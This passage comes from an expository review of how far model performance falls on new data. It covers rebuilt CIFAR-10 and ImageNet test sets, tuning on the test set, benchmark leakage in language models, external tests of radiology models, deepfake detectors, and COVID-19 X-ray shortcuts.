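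For CIFAR-10, however, one of their own experiments comes close. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts and tested models on each part in turn, after training them on the other four parts and the old test images. The held-out images came from the original collection, but researchers had not used them as the test set for comparing models. A network of the common VGG type scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on them, against 93.6% on the official test and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Two other models showed the same pattern. If the official score had been several points too high for every model, scores on the held-out parts should have been lower. The check isn't perfect, because the people who designed these models had used the same images for training.

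Several other explanations also turned out to be too small:

- **Near-copies.** About 800 of the 10,000 original test images were nearly identical to a training image, which is a mild form of leakage. Leaving them out would lower the score of a model with 93% accuracy by only 0.6 points.
- **Training settings.** A search for better settings raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.3% to 85.8%.
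- **Images that are hard for anyone.** Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in each set. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones, though there were only 115 of those.

Recht and colleagues also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. By the divergence estimate described in the previous section, the two sets are almost the same, yet typical networks were 8 percentage points less accurate on the new one. This kind of check would not have predicted the drop, though the networks trained for it had only 3,200 training images and may have missed a subtle difference.

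### How the choice of photographs changes the result

Recht and colleagues showed how much results on ImageNet depend on the way selection frequencies are used to choose images. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, each with a different rule for using these frequencies, and removed wrongly labelled images from all three.

| Rule for choosing ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
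|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original test (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take any photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first and last rows differ by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks of the years after AlexNet. A team that used only the last rule would have reported that ImageNet models do slightly better on new photographs.

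The first of the three rules seems to give the fairest comparison. The average selection frequency was 0.71 for the original photographs and 0.73 for the new ones, so the new ones should have been no harder to recognise. That made the 12-point drop in accuracy puzzling.

### Noisy ratings made the new photographs harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, which is the share of workers who would select it if a very large number were asked. These estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, but the errors do not cancel here because the two groups of photographs started out different. ImageNet's had already been selected for clarity, while the Flickr pool was raw search results.

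For example, suppose every image is either clear or unclear, and that 90% of workers would select a given clear image and 60% would select an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of the images in ImageNet are clear, compared with 20% in the Flickr pool.

1. Take the images that exactly 8 of 10 workers selected. A clear image gets this result 19% of the time and an unclear one 12% of the time.
2. In ImageNet, where most images are clear, about 86% of the images with this result are clear.
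3. In the Flickr pool, where most are unclear, only 29% of the images with this result are clear. Most of the others are unclear images that got lucky with their ten workers.
4. A researcher who matches an "8 out of 10" from ImageNet with an "8 out of 10" from Flickr will therefore usually match a clear image with an unclear one.

The ratings that the researcher used for matching cannot reveal the problem, since they agree exactly. Finding it takes fresh ratings from other workers.

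Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simple model. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency and $n$ the number of workers who rate it. In the Flickr pool, $s$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In ImageNet, it follows one with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$, which leans towards higher frequencies. The matched test set then has the distribution

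$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

The rebuilt test set is a mixture of the distribution the researchers wanted and the unfiltered pool. To turn the Flickr distribution into ImageNet's, they would have to accept each image with a probability proportional to $s$, the chance that a worker selects it. But they see only $k$, the number of the $n$ workers who selected it, and matching on $k$ accepts images in proportion to $k + \alpha$. Since $k$ averages $ns$, an image's real chance of acceptance is proportional to $ns + \alpha$. The $\alpha$ is the same for every image, however unclear, so it lets in part of the unfiltered pool.

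With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the new test set is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% raw Flickr. The average true frequency is 0.60 in ImageNet and 0.50 in the Flickr pool, so it is 0.57 in the new set. Adding workers reduces the bias (with 40, the raw share falls to 9%), but no finite number of workers removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the effect on the real photographs. They had 40 workers judge each image, in grids that mixed old and new ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new photographs were less clear after all. Both figures are higher than the earlier ones, probably because this time only workers with a good record could take part.

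The original ratings contain the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with ratings from five of the ten workers, the drop in accuracy grew from about 12 points to 14, as the model predicts for noisier ratings.

To see how much of the drop this explains, they weighted the ImageNet-V2 photographs so that their selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Weighting by the raw 40-worker ratings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but those ratings are still somewhat noisy, so this corrects too little. The jackknife, a standard statistical method for removing such bias, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A model that estimated the true frequencies behind the ratings left $3.6 \pm 1.5$ points unexplained.

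About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from photographs that people were also less sure about. This is still a distribution shift, and the models do perform worse on such photographs. But the shift was an accident of data collection, and this part of the drop is not evidence that models fail on new photographs as clear as the old ones.

The other 3.6 points may include test-set overfitting, further differences between the photographs, or bias that the correction missed. For example, two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, have approved ImageNet's photographs, while only the second group has approved the new ones. Unless the remaining differences made the new photographs easier, test-set overfitting on ImageNet accounts for at most about 5 points, and probably less.

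The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the ImageNet slope was $1.13 \pm 0.05$ before the correction and $1.01 \pm 0.09$ after it. Newer models keep their lead on new photographs, but there is no longer good evidence that the lead grows. The margin of error extends down to a slope of 0.92, which would allow for a little overfitting. The correction does not affect the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69, because the researchers did not match those images on workers' ratings.

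### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The rebuilt tests measure overfitting only indirectly, as the part of the accuracy drop that other causes don't explain. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) produced overfitting deliberately. Some researchers choose training settings by their test scores. The developers of BERT and RoBERTa, two well-known language models, chose among training runs using the same data on which they reported scores, because the benchmark's real test labels are secret.

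The experiment used five datasets: CIFAR-10, a small artificial one called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from a collection called GLUE. For each dataset, Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs with each of eight types of model. In every run they split the data afresh, trained a model with each of 30 random combinations of settings, and scored all 30 models on the validation set and the test set, for a total of 36,000 models. They then compared the test score of the model that did best on the validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set. The difference is the inflation caused by tuning on the test set.

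| Dataset | Test examples per run | Average inflation, by type of model | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | none |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | one neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | none |
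| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | none |

Inflation was largest on the smallest test set. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

The rankings barely changed because tuning on the test set helped every model by a similar amount. This holds only if every model is tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and the others on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models moved up in the ranking.

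The slopes could not rule out a similar gain for every model. The experiment shows that such a gain occurs, but on CIFAR-10 it is only about a tenth of a point, far too small to explain drops of 3 to 15 points.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, and the results support this. The models tuned on validation data averaged 86.2% and those tuned on test data 86.1%, so the small advantage of tuning on test data had disappeared. The validation-tuned models scored 7.7 points below their 93.9% average on CIFAR-10, even though their settings had been chosen without looking at the CIFAR-10 test images.

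The experiment leaves some kinds of overfitting untested. Fregonara and colleagues drew all the settings at random before seeing any scores. According to the theory in the previous section, scores can be inflated much more when people use earlier results to decide what to try next. Each run also tried only 30 combinations, far fewer than a whole field tries over ten years, though one repetition with 100 combinations again gave a small effect. The CIFAR-10 models were types that had already done well on that benchmark. If researchers had fitted the designs themselves to those 60,000 images, both scores being compared would include the benefit, so the difference between them would not show it.

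Data from Kaggle competitions fill part of this gap. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest and use them to decide what to try next. The final ranking uses another part, which the organiser keeps hidden. The two parts usually come from the same collection, so a lower score on the hidden part points to test-set overfitting rather than distribution shift. This is close to the comparison that Recht and colleagues could not make. Rebecca Roelofs and her co-authors examined more than a hundred competitions in a 2019 meta-analysis. Fregonara and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their own result that overfitting is small and leaves rankings unchanged. However, researchers use a popular benchmark for years, much longer than the months a competition lasts.

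### Fresh questions for language models

Researchers have also rebuilt tests for models that work with text. In 2020 John Miller and colleagues wrote new questions for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a passage from Wikipedia. Models did about as well on new Wikipedia passages as on the old ones, so years of reusing the original test set had not noticeably inflated the scores. They did worse when the passages came from newspaper articles, Reddit posts or product reviews instead.

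Large language models brought a new difficulty because they learn from huge amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks are published online with their answers. GSM1k, an early response from 2024, contains about a thousand new school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little accuracy.

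*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much of a test a model may have been exposed to. The researchers gave base models (language models before the training that turns them into assistants) some solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after their answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with other questions from the same test, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions word for word, along with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. The GSM8K score of a model like ERNIE cannot show how well it would do on new problems. A later section covers such leakage.

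The same researchers also re-tested two models on MaxxBench, which takes 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, along with the correct solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. With 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about five points, although using the same tasks in both versions makes the comparison more precise than that.

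*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats these drops as a sign that developers have fitted their models to the familiar tasks. That is plausible, but the altered tasks may also be harder. One way to find out would be to test a model that could not have seen the original tasks or been tuned to them. If its score dropped just as much, familiarity would not be the cause.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that a small change can make a question much harder. All versions of their questions were new. They wrote simple questions about text and images, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and made variants of each by changing names, order or layout. They kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it and at least three of four people had answered the first version correctly. The final set had 544 questions,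 in 136 families of four. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 were released after the questions were finished.

In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked by hand that all four had the same logic and a clear answer.

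On average, though, the variants were not much harder than the first versions. Kelly and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and estimated how often a model would answer it correctly four times in a row. For the 12 best models, this share differed by at most 4.5 points between first versions and variants. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, scored 95.6% on first versions and 93.2% on variants. Part of this small difference may arise because the researchers usually discarded the easiest variant in each family. When neither version had been public, strong models lost little accuracy on the changed questions. The drops of 13 and 16 points on MaxxBench therefore seem more likely to be an effect of familiarity, though changes may affect programming tasks differently.

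Kelly and colleagues' headline result is a much larger drop, but it comes from a stricter measure. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. Gemini 4 Carbon was correct on 95.6% of single tries. With each version counted separately, it answered 93.8% of the questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures on the four versions of a question were unrelated, it would pass the stricter measure on $0.938^4 = 77.4\%$ of the questions, close to its measured score of 80.5%. Almost the whole drop thus comes from small error rates compounding, and none of it requires a change in the data.

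Once new questions are published, later models may see them in training. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which keep adding recently released questions and programming problems for this reason. Another approach is to generate questions automatically. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three models from early 2026 by asking them to guess answer options that a reader could not work out from the question. The models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on older benchmarks, which suggests that they remembered some of the older questions.

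Fresh questions reduce the risk of leakage, but as with ImageNet-V2, each new batch may be harder or easier than the last. Comparing several models on the same batch avoids this problem, but comparing one model's scores from year to year requires measuring the difficulty of both batches. People's results may be a poor guide to that difficulty. Across the types of question that Kelly and colleagues wrote, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Counting objects in a picture, for example, was among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for models.

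## External tests at other hospitals and in real use

A test at another hospital can differ from the original in far more ways than a rebuilt test set can, including the patients, the scanners and even the definition of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first external tests of neural networks that read X-rays. Their study remains a useful example because they also ran an experiment to find out why the score fell.

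### A pneumonia model at three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources.

| Source | X-rays | Average age of patients | X-rays showing pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University's network of hospitals | 3,807 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

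Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai also used a looser definition of pneumonia than the other two sources. A program read the radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The high prevalence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai therefore probably reflects both sicker patients and the looser definition.

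Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. No patient from NIH or Mount Sinai appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the AUC of each model on each test set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
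| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both models trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Neither was significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia. The margin of error there is about 0.08 either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate drop in performance.

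The jointly trained model had the best internal score, 0.931, on a test that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai patients, but it scored 0.815 in Indiana. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the same model scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the models trained at each hospital.

The AUC measures how often a program ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, taken over all pairs of the two. Pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. By a rough calculation from the prevalences and test set sizes, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 73% of pairs. A program that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these right. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the program can only guess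 and gets half right. It gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they tested this rule.

A network can apply the rule only if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which looks different at each hospital. The network could also use other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

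The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed these differences only when they later looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a model could use the type of machine as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

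The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore poor evidence that the joint model recognised pneumonia less well in Indiana. It did at least as well there as when tested separately on either hospital it was trained on. The pooled score would mislead even a doctor at NIH. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of patients without it in the pooled test, but in only 23% at both Indiana and NIH.

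### An experiment that changed only the prevalence

To test whether differences in prevalence could cause such a gap, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients. Each group had 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, equal among men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each group and tested it on other patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana data.

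| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal at the training hospitals, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal score rose by up to 0.16, while the external score in Indiana did not rise. A difference in prevalence between training hospitals is therefore enough on its own to create a large gap between internal and external scores.

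The experiment does not show that the shortcut made the models worse in Indiana. Their scores there appear to drop from 0.732 to 0.641, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.09. The shortcut also cannot explain why the score of the model trained only on NIH data fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, since that model never had two hospitals to tell apart in training. Zech and colleagues lacked the detailed patient information needed to find the cause of that drop.

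### How often scores fall, and by how much

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies that had tested a neural model on outside data. Of the 86 models in these studies, 70 (81%) scored lower on outside data than on internal data. Scores fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 models (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). If the internal and external scores differed only by chance, only about half the models would be expected to score lower externally.

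Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 535 papers from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of those studies (22%), close to the share of substantial falls that Yu and colleagues found. The average combines different measures, including accuracy, AUC and the overlap between a model's outline of an organ and a doctor's, so it is only a rough guide to how much any one model's performance will fall.

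A single measure can also hide a change in the kinds of mistakes a model makes. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. Sensitivity fell from 89% in internal tests to 83% in external ones, so the models missed a larger share of cancers, while specificity was about the same (83% and 85%). But the internal and external figures come from different sets of studies, so the difference may partly reflect which models researchers chose to test externally.

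Results can also vary widely from one external site to another. Zech and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which networks that detect eye disease had AUCs ranging from 0.889 to 0.983 at outside hospitals. A team that tested at only one of those hospitals could have reported a modest result or an excellent one, depending on the hospital.

### Parkinson's disease: some models held, others fell sharply

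*Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that detect the disease from brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%. Only 20 studies (7.6%) tested on data from another group of patients, site or dataset, and only ten of those gave directly comparable internal and external figures.

| Data | External test | Measure | Internal | External |
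|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | A hospital in Jammu, India | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| EEG (electrical activity of the brain) | University of Iowa | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Several types combined | Two other collections | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| EEG | Across three university datasets | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| EEG | University of Iowa | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| MRI scans | 40 scans from another dataset | Accuracy | 96% | 67% |
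| Voice | Outside clinic and new English speech | AUC | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Voice | Italian and English recordings | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Markers in body fluids | University of Pennsylvania | AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Handwriting | Languages left out of training | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | about 38% to 65% |

Scores rose in two of the ten comparisons and fell in eight. Three of the falls were less than five points of accuracy, but the scores of both voice models and the handwriting model fell much further. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing between two classes gives 50%. The handwriting model scored below that on at least one language. The change of language could plausibly explain the falls for the handwriting model and the second voice model, but the recording equipment and the patients also changed.

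The type of data does not reliably predict how accuracy will change. MRI models had both the largest gain, 1.8 points, and the largest loss, 29 points. That loss is too large for the small test set to explain, because 27 correct scans out of 40 give a Wilson interval of about 52% to 80%, far below the original 96%.

A higher score on outside data does not always mean that a model is robust. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model trained and tested on all available images, with unreliable labels, may do better on outside data if a doctor has selected clear cases and labelled them by hand, because that test is easier. Some of the Parkinson's models that kept their accuracy were also tested on very few patients, with as few as 42 scans in one study.

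### What the reviews cannot show

Most models are never tested externally. In the radiology review by Kelly and colleagues, 31% of studies included an external test, counting tests on public datasets. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external tests in 18.8% of 213 studies published since 2018. None of the 213 reported how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of data source. The classification models had an average AUC of 0.960, but nobody knows how well most of them would perform at another hospital.

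Published external tests may make the average fall in accuracy look too small, because a team whose model fails at a second hospital has less reason to publish the result. Kelly and colleagues suspected this bias because so many of the published models did well in both internal and external tests.

Another kind of selection makes the falls in accuracy look larger. Pinto Neto and Pinho recorded the best model in each study, and a score chosen this way tends to fall in any re-test, even on new patients from the same hospital. Among the Parkinson's studies, smaller ones also tended slightly to report higher accuracy, mainly where researchers used cross-validation, as would happen if internal scores were inflated.

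A result from a small external test is uncertain. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections*, a 2026 study of CT scans, had 30 patients in its external group. It reports results per slice, which makes the test look larger than it is.

The reviews rarely show why a score fell. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with larger falls and found none. As with ImageNet, researchers would need unused data from the original source, here new patients from the first hospital, to tell whether the new test was harder or the original score was inflated.

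### Deepfake detectors on material from the internet

Deepfakes are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI. The people who make them keep adopting new tools and may try to avoid detection, a problem that pneumonia models do not face.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Most items came through TrueMedia.org, a free service that journalists and later the public used to check suspicious material. The team established which items were real by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI. They then tested nine published detectors with their original weights, and again after further training on 60% of the new collection. The table gives the AUCs, with the last column measured on the remaining 40%.

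| Detector | Type | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
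| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues summarise the falls in AUC as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the figures in their table give about 41% for video. Percentages understate the loss because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. A detector that falls 50%, from 1.00 to 0.50, has lost all its ability to separate real from fake.

These falls are much larger than the typical fall in radiology, partly because people tended to submit material they could not judge for themselves. The collection therefore contains more difficult cases, both real and fake, than a random sample of posts would. As with ImageNet-V2, how the researchers obtained the examples affects the size of the drop.

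Accuracy also fell because some of the material was unfamiliar. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. After further training on a collection that included such videos, the gap shrank to 5.4%. The audio detectors also improved greatly with further training, so much of their failure came from the difference between old and new data. But the last column of the table reports an internal test on the new collection, so it does not show how accurate these detectors would be on next year's fakes.

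For images, the poor result after further training was partly due to how the researchers did that training. UFD ended up calling every image fake, which made it 63% accurate because most of the images were fake. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81% on the same benchmark using the same basic approach with other networks and better training settings. They also retrained all the weights, whereas UFD trains only a final layer on top of a fixed network, so settings alone do not explain the 18-point gain. The original detectors still did badly without further training.

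Detectors also lose accuracy on other collections from outside the laboratory, by varying amounts. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media since 2018. Among detectors from universities or governments, the best AUC was about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. With so few examples, these top scores may be partly due to luck.

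In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All eight did worse than on their usual benchmarks, and the accuracy of one, LAA-Net, fell from 99% to 69%.

Yang and colleagues also tested a possible cause directly. They took videos from existing collections and added the kinds of overlays people put on social media clips. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had been 99.8% accurate on the original videos in one collection, DeeperForensics.

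| Addition to the test videos | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Scrolling viewer comments | 82.0% |
| Subtitles | 72.6% |
| Stickers and emojis | 67.3% |
| Watermarks | 65.8% |

The additions do not change whether a face is fake, so they must have caused the fall. They probably do not fully explain the failures on real clips, because accuracy on those clips improved by only about 5% when the researchers also added such material to the training data. New methods of making deepfakes probably account for some of the rest.

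### Commercial products and evaluations in use

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors from companies that worked with TrueMedia.org, using the versions available in December 2024. The companies had not seen the test data. The best products were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The researchers estimate that trained human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items.

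The audio figure may be too high. When the team could not tell from a recording's source whether it was fake, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. This biases the labels towards the detectors' answers.

The best image detector was right 99% of the time when it called an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. That could suit a website that wants to avoid accusing people wrongly, but it would be less useful to a journalist checking whether a picture is safe to publish.

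Lin and colleagues likewise found that paid detectors usually did better than free ones. This may be because paid detectors are updated regularly and trained on more varied data. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most of the advantage comes from training data, because the best free video and audio detectors came close to the paid ones after further training.

Both studies tested the detectors on material that researchers had already collected. A prospective evaluation is a stricter test, in which researchers fix the model in advance and then test it on cases as they arrive, including the blurred images and unusual patients they might leave out of a dataset. Such evaluations are rare in medicine. Only 13 of the 535 radiology studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed were prospective, and only one of those evaluated a model in real-world use. Pinto Neto and Pinho found no prospective clinical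 evaluation among the 264 Parkinson's studies they reviewed, which run to March 2026.

External tests on stored images cannot replace tests in real use, because a model can stay accurate at every new hospital and still be of little help. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" therefore show the tube, and a model may learn to detect that. Doctors at other hospitals use the same treatment, so the model could pass an external test. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they do not have a tube yet.

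## Experiments on what models learn from their training data

An external test usually changes several things at once, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time, either in the training data or in the test images. They have looked especially closely at models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, because many of these had very high published accuracy in 2020 and similar models then did badly on X-rays from other hospitals.

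### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of an X-ray

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many teams had taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly, so a network can score well by recognising the source. This is the extreme case of the unequal prevalence that Zech and colleagues created in their experiment. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that some teams had compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who did not. Lung size alone would have been enough to tell the two classes apart.

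DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset of the same kind. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from the NIH Clinical Center. A standard network trained on these data did very well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

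The researchers then checked other explanations for the gap. It was just as large with simpler models, so the size of the network did not explain it. The images from scientific papers might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

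To find out which features the network used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the image edges, the shoulders and the markers that show left and right. The researchers then edited X-rays to test these features directly:

- **Markers.** They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave for the negative X-ray rose about a million times, and the odds for the positive one fell to about 1/280 of what they had been. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds of the negative X-ray by more, and none lowered those of the positive one by more.
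- **Shoulders.** In the positive images, the shoulders tended to be nearer the top edge. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its odds about 700 times.

The edits show that the network used features unrelated to the disease. But these figures come from individual images, so they don't show how much of the overall score depended on each feature.

Taking both classes from similar sources helps but may not be enough. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, using one source for each class. Before training, they cropped the images to the lungs, which removes most markers.

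| Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Source of other pneumonia X-rays | AUC on the same sources | AUC on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | Valencia region, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, which can happen when a shortcut is associated with the wrong answer on new data, as in the earlier calculation with a hospital marker. The second network did better on new sources, though some of them differed from the first network's, and its AUC still fell by a third of a point. One possible reason is that the two Spanish collections were less alike than they seem. DeGrave and colleagues, who found a similar gap using these collections, note that one came from a single hospital and the other from several, over different periods.

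Some shortcuts, like the chest tubes described earlier, also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, in images from sources not used in training. If more men than women test positive everywhere, a network can use sex to help predict the disease and keep part of its score in an external test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, though they inferred this share rather than measuring it.

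### Changing the comparison group

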